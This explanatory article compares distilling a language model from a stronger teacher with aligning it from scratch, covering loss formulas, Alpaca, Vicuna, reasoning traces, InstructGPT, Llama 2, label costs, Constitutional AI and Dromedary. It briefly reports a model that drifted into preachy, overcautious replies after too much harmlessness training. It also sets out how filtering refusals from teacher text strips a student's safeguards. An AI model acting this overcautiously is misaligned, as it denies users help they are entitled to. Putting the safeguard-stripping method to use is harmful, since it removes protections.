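# Distilling a stronger model or aligning from scratch: cost, inherited bias and the limits of surpassing the teacher

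## Two ways to teach a model how to behave

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Turning it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests takes further training, which needs a signal that marks one answer as better than another. In distillation, the developer takes that signal from a stronger model that already behaves roughly as wanted. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model trained on its outputs is called the student. In from-scratch alignment, the developer creates the signal from human work, written principles and automatic checks, without using the outputs of any stronger outside model.

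A model's alignment (how it behaves) and its capability (what it can do) don't always transfer together in distillation, so a student might pick up its teacher's manner but little of its skill. People commonly conflate the two when they say that distillation is cheap, that the student takes on the teacher's biases and refusals, and that a student cannot surpass its teacher.

### What a base model lacks

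Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. According to Fortune (2022), if a user told OpenAI's GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well write similar phrases instead of explaining it. Those phrases are a reasonable guess at how a web page would continue.

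Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute the problem to the training objective. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and a bigger model trained on the same objective is still doing the wrong task. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give an example. If half of all people believe a falsehood, a model that faithfully predicts human text would assert it in roughly half of its answers on the subject. The model should know about the belief without asserting it that often.

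On this account, further training mostly selects among things the model can already do. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says this training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had and used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That proportion is a poor guide to current practice. The AI research newsletter Interconnects argues in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the best models now need reinforcement learning at scale, which spends most of its compute on generating answers. Further training can therefore add capability as well as shape behaviour, and a comparison of the two routes has to measure both.

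### Learning from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its standard loss, the quantity that training drives down. Their models sorted inputs such as images into classes. A classifier of this kind computes a raw score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over all classes j.

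T is the temperature, normally 1, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly across the classes. An ordinary label for a photograph of a BMW gives only the correct class. A teacher's probabilities, known as soft labels, also include a small chance that the BMW is a garbage truck and a far smaller chance that it is a carrot. The ratios between these probabilities show how the teacher generalises. At a temperature of 1, many of the probabilities are too close to zero to affect training, so Hinton and his co-authors raised T for both teacher and student during training, then set the student's back to 1 afterwards.

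With p for the teacher's softened probabilities and q for the student's, the student minimises

T² × KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i)/q(i)).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures, which matters when a developer mixes in a second loss on the true labels. (The 2015 paper writes the soft-label loss as a cross-entropy. That differs from the KL divergence only by the teacher's own entropy, which the student cannot change.)

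The method worked well on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they adjusted a single value to correct the student's general tendency to under-predict 3s, it recognised 98.6% of those in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. This signal is efficient but hard to audit, because someone reading the training examples would have found no 3s in them.

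For a language model, the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the loss applies at every position in a text. *Beyond Output Matching* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2023) writes the loss as a sum of KL(teacher ‖ student) over all positions. The student's developer therefore needs the teacher's full probability distribution at each position, and the two models must share a vocabulary.

Text-only distillation doesn't use the teacher's probabilities. The teacher generates answers to a set of prompts, and the student trains on them by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts and answers. *On-Policy Distillation*, a write-up from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that sampled text leads to the same objective as matching the full distribution. Supervised fine-tuning penalises the student by −ln q(y) for each teacher answer y. Averaged over many answers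 drawn from the teacher, this penalty equals KL(p ‖ q) plus the teacher's entropy, so the best possible student is the same in both cases. But each example gives the student less information when it contains only text, because each position shows only the chosen token and not the alternatives.

Both methods train the student on text as the teacher would write it. Once in use, the student makes early mistakes that the teacher never makes, finds itself in situations absent from its training, and drifts further off. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers. The teacher then runs over each answer once and returns the probability that it would have given to every token, and the student's penalty for a token is

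ln q(token) − ln p(token).

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 1%, the penalty is ln 50, about 3.9. The average penalty over text the student generates is KL(student ‖ teacher), the reverse of the direction used in the 2015 loss. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this single-token version as the lightest and most common. A fuller version compares the two models on several likely tokens at each position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the 16 tokens to which the student gives the highest probability.

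In an example from Thinking Machines, the student had to work out how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but the student did the sum as if nothing melted. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that followed predictably from everything before it.

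A teacher can also serve as a judge. The student writes answers, the teacher scores them or picks the better of two, and these judgments become the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The student learns to write answers the teacher rates highly without training on the teacher's own text. Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese developers, as quoted by Interconnects, include the claim that one of them used Anthropic's model Claude to grade answers against rubrics.

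A developer's access to the teacher determines which of these methods it can use. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) distinguishes soft labels, which need open access to the model, from generated text, which also works with a closed teacher. Interconnects likewise holds that models behind a paid interface do not expose the information that the 2015 method requires. On-policy distillation also needs open access, because the teacher has to assign probabilities to text that it did not write.

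| Method | What the teacher supplies | Possible through a closed paid interface |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-label distillation | Probabilities over the vocabulary at each position | No |
| Text-only distillation | Written answers | Yes |
| Teacher as judge | Scores or choices between answers | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for the tokens the student wrote | No |

"Possible" in the last column means technically possible, but providers' terms of service have for years forbidden customers from distilling their models for competitive purposes.

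### Making the signal in-house

The simplest training signal to produce without a teacher model is the human demonstration. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the base model is trained on them by supervised fine-tuning. This is the same procedure as text-only distillation, except that people write the answers instead of a teacher model. Good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write.

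Comparing two answers is often easier than writing one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that. Human raters see pairs of answers from the model and mark the better one; the marked pairs are preference data. The developer fits a reward model to them, a second network that gives each answer a score r. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so a larger gap in score means a clearer preference. The language model then trains to raise

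average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model).

The number β sets how heavily training penalises drift from the starting point. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the penalty is necessary because maximising reward alone collapses the model onto a degenerate distribution. The reward is also limited by the raters' judgement. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and they don't claim to have captured human values more broadly.

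Written principles replace much of the human rating. The developer writes down what a good answer looks like, and a model marks which of two answers fits these principles better. Rafailov and colleagues describe the human contribution in such schemes as weak supervision in the form of a rubric. The method counts as from-scratch alignment if the developer's own model does the marking, but if a stronger outside model does, it is an example of the teacher-as-judge method.

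Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and the program checks the result and rewards a correct attempt. The check takes little compute and is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. A program can also check few questions of conduct, and it can't check whether a refusal was justified.

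### A refusal, worked through

Take a borderline question, say one about the lethal dose of a common medicine, that a teacher refuses 70% of the time. Suppose the developer of the student would rather see 10%. To keep the arithmetic small, treat all refusals as one outcome and all answers as the other, and write q for the student's probability of refusing. The distillation loss is

0.7 × ln(0.7/q) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/(1 − q)).

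The loss reaches its minimum, zero, at q = 0.7. At the 10% the developer wants, it is about 1.03, so training would push the student back up towards 70%. Reversing the KL divergence, as on-policy distillation does, leaves the minimum in the same place. The formula contains only the teacher's and student's refusal rates, with no term for how often a model ought to refuse, so the student would copy the 70% just as closely if it were too low.

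Reinforcement learning has such a term, the reward. The objective with the β penalty has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues give as

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the formula as tilting the old model toward responses with higher reward. The student that refuses 70% of the time has refusal odds of 7 to 3. The target of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the odds have to fall by a factor of 21. The reward for answering must therefore exceed the reward for refusing by β × ln 21, or about 3.04β.

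For that to happen with β at 0.1, the answer's reward must exceed the refusal's by about 0.30, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that raters prefer the answer in about 58% of comparisons. With β at 1, they would have to prefer it in about 95%. The developer chooses β and so decides how far a given preference moves the model. If it sets β too close to zero, even a slight preference for answering would remove refusals altogether. If raters preferred the refusal instead, the refusal rate would rise above 70%. These results describe the ideal solution, which real training only approximates.

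A developer that distils from text alone can still avoid the problem if it recognises refusals in the teacher's text and deletes most of them before training. To cut the refusal rate from 70% to 10%, it must keep only one refusal in 21. The factor is the same as before because deleting examples and rewarding answers both reweight the teacher's behaviour using a judgement the teacher did not supply. The student has to inherit the teacher's 70% refusal rate only if its developer adds no judgement of its own.

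### A range between the two routes

The worked example started reinforcement learning from a distilled student, and developers do the same. According to Thinking Machines, Alibaba's Qwen team ran reinforcement learning on a small model that had first learned from a teacher's text. The later rewards can override what the model learned from the teacher. Developers can also use both signals at once. Miles, a training system described by LMSYS (2026), lets a developer add the teacher's grading to an ordinary reward, or set the task reward to zero and train on the grading alone.

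The teacher often belongs to the same developer as the student, and Hugging Face lists several forms of this in recent models. Google trained Gemma 3 on a larger teacher. DeepSeek, for DeepSeek-V4, and NVIDIA, for Nemotron 3 Ultra, used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists, then distilled them all into a single student. The specialists are copies of the same base model, each trained further in one field, and are usually no bigger than the student. The coding company Cursor uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a hint about the desired behaviour, and the student learns from it without seeing the hint.

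Thinking Machines used an earlier version of a model to repair a later one. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a mixture of company documents and chat data improved its knowledge of the company but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the version before this training raised the score to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge.

For this comparison, a developer that distills its own teacher is still aligning from scratch. Any faults the student inherits are the developer's own, and no outside provider's terms apply. The developer also pays for the teacher, so it saves less than the student's cost alone suggests.

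### Three claims about distillation

Compared with aligning a model from scratch, distillation is claimed to be cheaper, to pass on the teacher's faults, and to limit the student to the teacher's level.

In theory, distillation should produce this saving. Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as mostly search, with the compute spent on finding strategies that work by trial and error. A student can learn the finished strategy without that search. It also gets feedback on every token, whereas a reward is a single number for a whole attempt. Anthropic, in the accusations that Interconnects reprints, says that competitors can acquire capabilities this way "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them. Interconnects is more reserved, and notes that a given teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse and that it takes research to find out why. The cost of distillation should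 include that research.

The refusal example shows why a distilled model inherits its teacher's faults by default. American officials have nearly the opposite worry, that developers will remove the teacher's safeguards. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign groups, mainly Chinese, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Its memo, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, says that distillation lets them "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Both worries can be right, since a developer may copy some habits without noticing and remove others on purpose. Each trait therefore needs its own test, because "the teacher's faults" is too coarse a category.

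The loss also gives a reason to expect a ceiling, since a perfect copy scores zero and no student can score lower by being better than its teacher. The same White House memo, according to Defense One (2026), says models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original", and the digit-reading student of 2015, with 74 errors to its teacher's 67, fits that pattern. Interconnects disagrees, citing a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of that lead to distillation from Opus inside the company. This is weak evidence because it is an outsider's inference about private training runs. Still, a student could surpass its teacher, because the loss defines only the target for imitation, and the student may also have a better base model, filtered data or later rewards of its own. A student can also stall well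 below the ceiling. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that a teacher with higher scores doesn't help unless it offers abilities that the student has not already met in training.

From-scratch training has a limit too. In the formula for the refusal example, reward multiplies the old probability, so an answer the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero however large the reward.

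## Alpaca and the 2023 copies of ChatGPT

In March 2023 a group at Stanford University used text-only distillation to turn a base model into an assistant for less than $600. The student was LLaMA 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that Meta had recently released, and the teacher was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project. The group gave the teacher these pairs as examples, and it generated 52,000 distinct instructions with answers for less than $500 in fees to OpenAI. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors and cost less than $100.

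The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and the teacher 89. Alpaca's answers were short because the teacher's were. But it seemed to make up facts more often than the teacher, and it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which stopped being true in 1974. The group allowed only academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models.

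Later that month, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) applied the same idea to about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Its developers paid nothing for the teacher's answers, and training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. They tested the models on 80 questions and had GPT-4 score each answer out of ten. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. The developers called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific". They had noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics, which was also one of Vicuna's weak subjects.

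These prices exclude the cost of pretraining the base model. LMSYS puts the pretraining of LLaMA 7B at 82,000 GPU-hours, about 3,400 times the 24 GPU-hours that Alpaca's fine-tuning took. Distillation was cheap for both groups because Meta had already paid for pretraining.

### Copying style and copying knowledge

Alpaca and Vicuna seemed close to their teachers when a judge read the answers and picked the better one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether benchmarks would show the same closeness. They trained students with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of data from ChatGPT. Most of the data was public text, including about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations.

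About 70 crowd workers compared the students with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, again without knowing which model wrote each answer, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. The prompts included no coding questions, because crowd workers could not review those reliably.

Training on the same broad mix of conversations left scores flat or lower on benchmarks of general knowledge and programming, and on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions. The researchers also tried a narrower form of imitation, in which they had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling Natural Questions and trained students on those alone.

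| Base model | Score before imitation | After broad ChatGPT conversations | After ChatGPT's factual question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. For the larger student, the narrow data closed 7 of the 11 points between the base model and ChatGPT, while the broad data widened the gap by 5. Format may explain some of this difference, because the test counts an answer only if it exactly matches a reference. A student trained to chat could therefore lose points for correct answers that are worded differently. Format would not explain the flat results on the other benchmarks.

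The students mostly learned style, meaning the tone, length and layout of an answer. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% after training on 150 million tokens of imitation data. When ChatGPT answered the same prompts a second time, it used a list again in 83% of cases, so the student had almost nothing left to learn about when to use one. The share of the student's answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, the student compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms in ChatGPT's usual format, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the comparison completely wrong.

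Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs, so Vicuna's 92% is weaker evidence of equal ability. A student can learn to resemble its teacher in conversation while the facts and skills it needs to answer correctly hardly change.

As imitation data increased, ratings by people and by GPT-4 soon levelled off, and benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. A larger base model raised both. Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of imitation data, roughly a thousandth of what pretraining uses. Like OpenAI in 2022, they think fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, and they add that imitating a teacher with more knowledge can even do harm. If the base model hasn't learned a fact in the teacher's answer, training rewards it for stating the fact anyway, which teaches it to guess. The same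 argument applies to answers written by knowledgeable people, so it isn't a reason to prefer from-scratch alignment.

Safety behaviour did pass to the students. On prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, their answers were less toxic than the base models', and the researchers say the students had learned to abstain much as ChatGPT does. This supports the claim that students inherit refusals, which was useful here. An automatic toxicity score can't show whether the students also learned to refuse harmless requests.

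The researchers concluded that a developer with an equally good base model could easily copy a competitor's persona, but imitation would not make up for a weaker base. They cautioned that they had used only supervised fine-tuning and fairly simple ways of collecting data, and that using a teacher as a judge might have produced better students.

### Better examples and better teachers

One response was to train the student on explanations as well as answers. Microsoft's Orca, also from 2023, learned from explanations that larger models had written, as *TraceForge* (2026) recounts. An explanation gives the student some of the steps between question and answer, which it would otherwise have to infer.

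Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, trained a model without a teacher. They fine-tuned the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves and took most of the rest from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum. Crowd workers judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of 300 prompts. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of Alpaca that the researchers had trained on the same base model with all 52,000 distilled examples.

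That last result is a fairly direct comparison of the two routes, and it favours human examples, but it depends on the kind of judgement that Gudibande and colleagues had found unreliable. The Stack Exchange answers in the training set all had at least 1,200 characters, whereas Alpaca had learned to give short answers, so raters may have been responding partly to length. The comparison is therefore better evidence about style than about knowledge.

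LIMA's training data included only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, which were enough to introduce refusals but not to make them reliable. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit.

These results led Zhou and colleagues to propose the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) supports only part of this. In its experiments on tasks such as mathematics, style levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving as more were added. Further training could also teach the model new information from after its pretraining ended.

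*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis more precise by measuring a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, where the program can use the pretrained model. After pretraining alone, a strong score was often possible but needed a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training cut that to less than a kilobyte. On this account, post-training makes existing ability much easier to reach, a larger effect than the word "superficial" suggests.

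Another reply concerned the quality of the teacher. Many open models of the time learned first from GPT-3.5's answers, then from GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers. Their developers credited much of the improvement to this second step, known as AI feedback. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) found that the feedback raised scores, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. But GPT-4 was also a better model than GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 wrote the answers instead, fine-tuning on those alone matched or beat the two-step method on every base model tested, and adding GPT-4's feedback brought little or no further benefit.

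They attribute the gains from feedback "virtually entirely" to the weak first teacher in the abstract, but "partly" in a figure caption. "Partly" is safer, because the gains also varied with the base model and the judge. GPT-4 or Claude did both the teaching and the final scoring, so some of a student's score might have come from sounding like the judge.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback can only reinforce answers that appear in the comparisons, and a weak student seldom produces good ones, so copying the teacher works better. If the student sometimes wrote answers above the 80th percentile, feedback could reinforce those and improve the student more than imitation would. They warn against extending their result to human feedback,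 which can improve on demonstrations that people struggled to write well.

### What reasoning traces changed

The copies of 2023 learned mostly from finished answers, while later students learned from reasoning traces, the working that some newer models write before they answer, including false starts and corrections. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors. Training raised the student's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 8 of 30 problems to 15. The teacher solved 18. When the researchers kept the student from ending its reasoning and inserted the word "Wait", it solved 17.

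This is much more than a change of tone, and it came from as few examples as LIMA used. The gain was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of specialist science questions, where the score rose from 49.0% to 56.6% without the forced extra reasoning.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained the same student on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model, and raised its AIME 2024 score from 5 problems to 17. (The 5 here and the 8 above are scores for the same untrained student, so a difference of two or three problems means little.) They then damaged a smaller set of 4,618 traces from another teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, to find out which parts the student needed. These are its average scores on four mathematics tests:

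| Training traces | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original student) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, explained solution kept | 49.5 |

The student could learn from traces full of wrong numbers as long as the steps came in a sensible order, though randomising every digit cut its average to 2.7%. In the last row, the student saw a worked solution with an explanation, similar to the help Orca's teachers gave, yet it scored lower than before training. For a student this strong, the useful part of a trace was the record of checking an idea and abandoning it.

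Student models learn even less from answers that show no working. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that three small students scored 30% to 75% on school mathematics problems after training on full traces, and 4% to 6% after training on final answers only. This is probably partly because the second group also learned to answer without working anything out.

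Style and knowledge are harder to separate in reasoning traces, because a habit of checking one's work is a kind of style but, unlike a confident tone, it makes answers more accurate. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) finds that a student of DeepSeek-R1 uses connecting words at rates similar to its teacher's, and suggests that this manner of reasoning may itself be more effective. The table above shows that the words alone account for little of the gain.

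These results don't show that a trace supplies knowledge the base model lacks. Li and colleagues got similar scores when they trained less than 5% of the student's parameters, which suggests to them that it was learning a pattern of reasoning and few new facts. The student already scored about 85% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, before it saw any traces. The 2023 finding that the base model matters most therefore still holds, but the results contradict the idea that imitation changes only the surface.

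Traces also made a teacher's outputs more valuable to competitors. According to Interconnects, fear of distillation is the likely reason Google soon stopped showing Gemini's traces to users. Hiding them gives only partial protection, because a developer can have another model write plausible reasoning for the visible answers. *TraceForge* cites earlier work that found such synthetic traces can teach a student better than answers alone, and in some settings better than the original traces.

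## Alignment from human labels and written principles: InstructGPT to Dromedary

Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003, could generate 52,000 answers for less than $500 because OpenAI had already paid people to teach its models how to answer. That model built on InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues trained on human demonstrations and rankings. A developer without a teacher model has to repeat this work or find a substitute for it.

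### Forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and the data company Scale AI. Applicants had to flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers chose people whose judgements were close to their own. The researchers then wrote instructions for each task and dealt with edge cases in a shared chat room.

The project also needed instructions for the model to follow. Users of the original GPT-3 seldom wrote any, so the contractors wrote the first prompts themselves. OpenAI trained an early model on the contractors' answers and let customers try it, and those customers supplied most of the prompts for the later stages.

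InstructGPT's training had three steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3 on about 13,000 demonstrations. In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine, so the whole set held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to score answers by minimising the loss −ln p, averaged over all pairs, where p is the Bradley–Terry probability of the contractor's choice.

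The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the better answer scores 2 points higher. Pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, so they contain less information than the same number of independent pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

The third step was reinforcement learning against the reward model, on another 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. It took about 12 times as much compute as the training on demonstrations, but the two together took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

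Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should draw only on the text supplied, the rate of invented facts fell from 41% to 21%. But reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, a loss the researchers call an "alignment tax". They recovered much of it by mixing pretraining text into the training. Behaviour changed far more than ability, as it did in the ChatGPT imitators of 2023, so this pattern isn't limited to distillation.

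### Llama 2 and the need for fresh labels

Meta used many more labels for the chat version of Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked how much better the chosen answer was.

Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. It had set aside millions of examples from outside datasets because a smaller number of careful ones gave better results. The researchers then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', which was a reason to spend the money on comparisons instead.

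Comparisons also go out of date, because a reward model trained on one version of the language model's answers can quickly lose accuracy as later versions answer differently. Meta therefore collected new labels every week and trained five successive versions with RLHF. A developer working this way must keep paying for human labels as long as the model keeps changing.

Even with all this data, Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the annotators' choice in only 63% of test comparisons. Its accuracy was 81% when annotators had called one answer significantly better and 55%, little more than chance, when they had called the difference negligible. Accuracy was still rising with more data when the project ended. Demonstrations from different vendors also led to markedly different models.

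### The price of a label

Published prices for labels vary with the task and with what the researchers count. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a person reads 304 words to compare two summaries, at $0.11 per 50 words. Its price for an AI label covers two passes through GPT-4. The estimate excludes annotator training, the higher rates of experts and the work of setting up the AI labelling. *HRLAIF* (2024) prices the ranking of nine answers to one prompt, with three annotators judging each pair. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) prices a simpler task, deciding whether a TikTok comment is hate speech. Its price for human labels is based on pay of £9 an hour and includes a pilot round and the platform's fee.

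| Task | Human price | AI price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 (GPT-4) | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* |
| Rank nine answers | about ¥150 | ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 (GPT-3.5) | *HRLAIF* |
| Classify one comment | $0.083 | about $0.001 (GPT-5.2) | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |

The price of AI labelling has also fallen quickly. At the GPT-4o rates given in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024), the two passes that cost 6 cents in 2023 would cost about half a cent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the price of human labour has not followed this trend.

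At 67 cents each, Meta's comparisons would have cost about $950,000. The actual cost was probably higher, because Meta's conversations were long and its annotators also wrote the prompts. Alpaca's teacher generated complete answers for about a cent each. Distillation therefore provides a cheap training signal, at least for a developer who doesn't have to pay to build the teacher.

Cheap labels can also be inaccurate. In *HRLAIF*, GPT-3.5 chose the better answer in about 56% of mathematics pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. A multi-stage labelling process raised this to 80%. *RLTHF* (2025) reserves human labelling for examples that an AI judge is likely to get wrong. With people labelling 6% of the data, each human label improved accuracy more than a label on a randomly chosen example, by a factor of about 16 on one dataset and about 5 on another.

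All the AI prices above are for OpenAI's models, so for most developers the saving comes from distillation. A developer aligning from scratch has to get the judgements from its own model.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, but only for an assistant's harmlessness. They began with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless. It answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, 42,496 written by people and 140,335 by a model. The researchers then gave the assistant a written principle and told it to criticise and rewrite its answer.

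When a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app. It then criticised this answer as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and rewrote it to advise against the idea. Each answer went through four rounds of critique and revision, each using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and skipping them made little difference in large models, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on these rewritten answers.

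In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another Anthropic model then compared them in a multiple-choice question that included the prompt and a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The probabilities it gave to the two answers became the label, which therefore recorded how strongly it preferred one. This produced 182,831 comparisons. Bai and his co-authors added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, fitted one reward model to the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF. People therefore still supplied more than 40% of the comparisons, and the method replaced human labels only for harm.

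Crowd workers judged the result less harmful than a model trained on human labels for harm, and about as helpful. The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because the instructions to raters had changed. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it told raters to pick the less harmful answer, which often meant one that refused to engage. For the final test, it told raters to prefer answers that explained their objections.

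That mismatch also shows the main practical advantage of written principles. A developer that changes its mind about refusals can edit a few sentences and generate new labels without hiring raters again. The researchers had to make a similar edit. After too much training, the model's replies became harsh, and it answered most of the provoking prompts by telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles seemed to help.

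### Dromedary

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) removed the human feedback that Constitutional AI had started from. They built their model, Dromedary, from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which had not been trained as an assistant. The human contribution was 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples, totaling fewer than 300 lines.

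First, the base model wrote about 367,000 prompts of its own. It started from the 175 seed tasks that Alpaca had also used and 20 kinds of question that a model is likely to get wrong, such as questions about future events.

Next, the base model answered the prompts with the principles and examples in its context. Each example showed the assistant choosing rules before it replied. In one, a user asked who is president in 2025, and the assistant wrote "internal thoughts" noting that its knowledge ended in 2021 and selecting the rules on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge. The base model followed this pattern for each new prompt, and 258,878 answers remained after filtering.

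They then fine-tuned the base model on these answers, with the principles, examples and thoughts removed. The resulting model no longer needed the 1,800 tokens of guidance, and it did better on alignment tests than the base model did with the guidance in its prompt, but its answers were too short. In the last stage, the researchers used distillation with their own model as the teacher. They prompted it to write at length, then trained the base model again on 358,777 of the longer answers.

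Dromedary learned its own name from 910 short pairs adapted from Vicuna, the only training material that came from another assistant's project. Developers have since tried to train full-scale models without outside teachers, as Microsoft says it did with MAI-Thinking-1.

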